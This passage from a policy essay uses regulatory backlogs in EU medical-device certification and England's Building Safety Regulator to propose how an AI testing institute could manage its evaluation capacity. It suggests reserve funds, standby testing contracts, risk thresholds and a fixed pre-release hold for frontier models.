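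In 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. IGJ's *Transitional periods for the MDR and IVDR*, a guide from the Dutch health inspectorate, explains that assessors could not have met the earlier deadline. Team-NB (2023), the assessors' trade association, welcomed the extension but warned that many manufacturers were applying late and sending incomplete documents.

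The assessors then ran short of work, and Europe lost some of the extra staff it had trained for one rush before the next one came. *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that assessors' capacity had risen significantly by May 2024, but some manufacturers still had not applied. Most had to apply by the end of that month to benefit from the extension. Manufacturers filed 5,563 applications between February and June 2024, but only 452 between October 2024 and February 2025, although a change in one assessor's counting method exaggerates the drop. In March 2025, Gert Bos, a consultant, said that assessors were "screaming for work" and laying off staff (Eglovitch (2025), in *EU device expert warns manufacturers not to wait until the last minute*).

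By February 2026, 52 notified bodies had received 32,898 applications under the device rules and issued 18,010 certificates. The difference does not measure the backlog, because some applications were refused or withdrawn, some sought changes to existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates. Waiting times are more informative. Among notified bodies that had issued certificates covering both a company's quality controls and a specific product, about half typically took 13 to 18 months and nearly a third took 19 to 24.

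Manufacturers cause much of this delay. Only 14 of the 52 assessors said more than half of the submissions they received were complete. When they gave reasons for refusing applications, they cited incomplete files 131 times and their own lack of resources 30 times. The second figure probably understates the shortage, since an understaffed assessor can accept an application and work on it slowly. Still, hiring more staff would not have fixed the incomplete files.

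In May 2026 the European Commission set time limits for assessments, with rules on when the clock stops (Eglovitch, 2026, *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*). An AI institute needs a similar rule for stopping the clock. Without one, a developer could supply a faulty model, spend three weeks fixing it, and then complain that the testers missed their deadline.

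Patients bore most of the risk of the extension, because devices approved under the weaker old rules could stay on sale for longer. Keeping the deadline would also have put patients at risk, since some devices would have disappeared from hospitals. The EU chose the less immediate danger, which was reasonable in 2023, but it would have had a better option if it had counted the available assessors before setting the first deadline.

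### The Building Safety Regulator

England created its Building Safety Regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Since 2023, companies have needed its approval before they start work on a high-rise residential building (a stage called gateway 2) and again before people move in (gateway 3). Under these rules, delays in approval hurt builders and people who need homes. In August 2025 the median gateway 2 approval for a new building took 43 weeks, against a target of 12, and the regulator approved only 39% of applications, according to Housing Today (2026).

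The regulator had just set up an "innovation unit" to replace its failing system for assembling teams of specialists. It also began sending batches of applications to outside engineering firms, which assess them under the regulator's oversight. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator triples rate of Gateway 2 decisions* (2026) reported that officials decided more than 700 applications in the last quarter of 2025, up from just over 200 in the first.

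In January 2026 the regulator left the Health and Safety Executive and became an arm's-length body of the housing ministry (Urban Living News, *Gateway 2 approvals move closer to 12-week target, says BSR*, 2026). Decisions had already tripled by then, so the move can't explain most of the improvement. The change in working methods is a better explanation.

According to official figures from the Building Safety Regulator (2026), its backlog of older new-build applications fell from 91 on 1 October 2025 to three on 25 February 2026. Over the same period, the total number of live new-build cases rose slightly, from 152 to 155, because the innovation unit's caseload grew from 27 to 123.

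The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives the position on 1 November 2026.

| Type of work | Decisions in 12 weeks | Live cases | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 183 | 20 weeks |
| Safety repairs to existing buildings | 122 | 292 | 32 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 1,116 | 30 weeks |

New-build approvals took less than half as long as in August 2025 but still well over the target time. The median also covers only decided cases. At 42 decisions every 12 weeks, the 183 live cases would take about a year to clear. Some will leave the queue sooner, because many applications never reach a decision. NFRC's *BSR Update* (2026), from a roofing trade body, reports that 298 applications, almost half of all submissions, were invalid or withdrawn between February and May. Refurbishment was doing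 worse. The regulator received 470 refurbishment applications in the 12 weeks and decided fewer than half as many.

The approval rate for new buildings had risen to 95%. The regulator says it works more closely with applicants, and well-prepared applications progress about 50% faster than poor ones. Better applications may well explain the rise, but the rate alone can't rule out that pressure to build homes has made officials less strict. Someone outside the regulator could check by reviewing a sample of approved designs.

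Kennedys' *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty* cites reports that delays at gateway 3 have left nearly 5,600 finished homes empty, although officials are supposed to decide within eight weeks. The queue for safety repairs is more troubling because residents remain in dangerous buildings while the regulator considers how to make them safe.

The government also caused a rush of applications to the regulator by introducing a building levy that developers had to pay from 1 October 2026. Applications for new high-rises rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to six in October. Officials had expected the rush and prepared by screening applications early and rejecting plainly inadequate ones. An AI levy or testing duty with a single start date could cause a similar rush, as AI companies hurried to release models before it applied. Staggering start dates by company would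 spread out the work.

### Paying for capacity before it is needed

A reserve fund is the simplest protection against a sudden rise in demand. In the earlier fee example, each extra test cost the institute $1 million, so $20 million would cover the direct cost of the 20 additional tests in a year with 60 requests. The fund could pay for computing power immediately, but training testers would take longer. NIST's new analysts needed about six months to get up to speed, and a leading developer could release three models in that time.

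The institute can get extra testers through standby contracts if it signs them before a rush. It would pay outside firms a retainer to keep some testers trained in its methods, cleared to handle secret material and free of conflicts of interest. The retainer matters because private firms don't keep idle specialists for long, as the European device assessors showed in 2025. In quiet months, the standby testers could repeat some of the institute's own evaluations to stay in practice and catch mistakes.

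The institute should contract with at least two firms, because NIST relied almost entirely on one and lost nearly all its capacity when that contract lapsed. Even two could be too few if developers and several governments wanted the same testers in the same month. Each contract should therefore guarantee a number of testers by a certain date, as well as set a price.

### Doing fewer tests, or faster ones

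Risk thresholds reduce the number of systems that need evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does on its own, and how many people it affects. They also ask whether existing oversight is good enough. For a frontier institute, severe and irreversible harm should probably count most.

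A single number is a poor way to decide which models need a full evaluation. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) similarly argues that security teams need to know whether attackers are using a software flaw and which systems are exposed, as well as the flaw's severity score. An institute could start with the computing power used to train a model, then run a quick screening test and ask who will have access to the model. It would reserve the full evaluation for models that looked dangerous on any of these measures.

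Any threshold will miss something, and NIST admits that its own criteria may miss serious flaws. The institute could keep four of its 40 evaluations for models chosen at random from those below the threshold. This would be a weak check. If one in ten of those models were dangerous, four tests would include at least one of them only about a third of the time:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

But over several years it would give the institute some evidence about the models it had decided to ignore.

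Automation could help with screening. NIST is building a system of AI agents to enrich its records, and its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a presentation of early results for September 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that NIST also asked the public 30 questions about modernising the database. The inspectors' experiment is a reason for caution, because when they used an AI model to score the severity of flaws, they found about as much inconsistency as among their human specialists. Automation makes scoring faster, but it doesn't settle what a score should mean when experts disagree.

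In AI evaluation, people found errors in automated scores during the international joint tests, which supports the same conclusion. An institute could use software to run thousands of trials on a model and have people examine the results that would change a decision. It should also avoid relying on a developer's model to grade that developer's next one.

Using foreign results could save even more work. Since 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has had a faster route to approval for drugs that certain trusted foreign regulators have already approved. An AI institute could likewise accept a foreign partner's cyber evaluation and spend its own time on dangers the partner has not tested for, or on languages the partner's staff do not speak.

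A government relying on another country's evaluation would need the details that a testing contract must specify, such as the version of the model and whether the safeguards were on. The US centre no longer publishes reports with these details, and much of the UK institute's research goes only to selected agencies and companies, so governments would need agreements to share the details confidentially. They should also repeat a few of each other's tests, because if ten countries rely on one evaluation, a single mistake misleads all of them.

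### Should a release wait when no evidence is ready?

Even a well-prepared institute will sometimes have no result on launch day. If nobody has decided in advance what to do, officials will have to improvise under pressure from a company that has already announced its product.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could generally release a model before it had been tested. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days after a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. That would be hard if nobody had tested the model, so a backlog would favour release. Under the Senate bill for compulsory testing in the Energy Department, a backlog could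 instead hold up every new model the bill covered.

One argument for making developers wait for a result before launch is that some mistakes can't be undone, above all the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Another is that it gives developers a reason to help. A developer that cannot launch without a result will supply a complete model early, answer questions quickly and lobby for a larger institute, whereas one that can launch anyway loses nothing by giving testers access only two days before launch. The gap in European device applications after the 2024 deadline suggests that companies quickly lose interest in an assessment they can put off.

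Opponents of waiting can point to the 43-week delay at the Building Safety Regulator, which would be absurd for a product that its developer replaces every two months. A small company could run out of money while waiting. A government could also block a company it disliked by starving the institute of staff, without finding anything wrong with the company's model. Some delays would make people less safe, as they do for residents waiting for building repairs. If a developer has fixed a serious fault in its safeguards, holding back the new version keeps the faulty one in use. Security teams also need capable models to find and repair software flaws, though attackers want the same models.

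A fixed hold on models above a risk threshold would be a better rule than an open-ended wait or automatic release for every model. The hold would start when the developer had supplied everything the testers need, and might last 30 days, with one extension of the same length if the institute published its reasons. If there was still no result, the developer could offer the model to a limited group of vetted customers while testing continued, but could not publish the model's weights until the institute had finished. Models below the threshold could go on sale at once, and urgent safety fixes could skip the queue.

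Thirty days is only an example, and it may be too short for a difficult biological test. The limited release would also be a partial approval by default, which is hard to accept if early tests suggest that a model could help someone make a pathogen. In that case, the responsible official should be able to use that preliminary evidence to extend the hold, subject to a quick right of appeal like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

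The institute should also say publicly when it has not tested a model, so that customers don't assume the model has passed. If it missed the time limit for more than, say, one model in ten, the law could release money from the reserve automatically and call in the standby testers. The cost of the backlog would then show up in the government's accounts, where ministers would find it harder to ignore.
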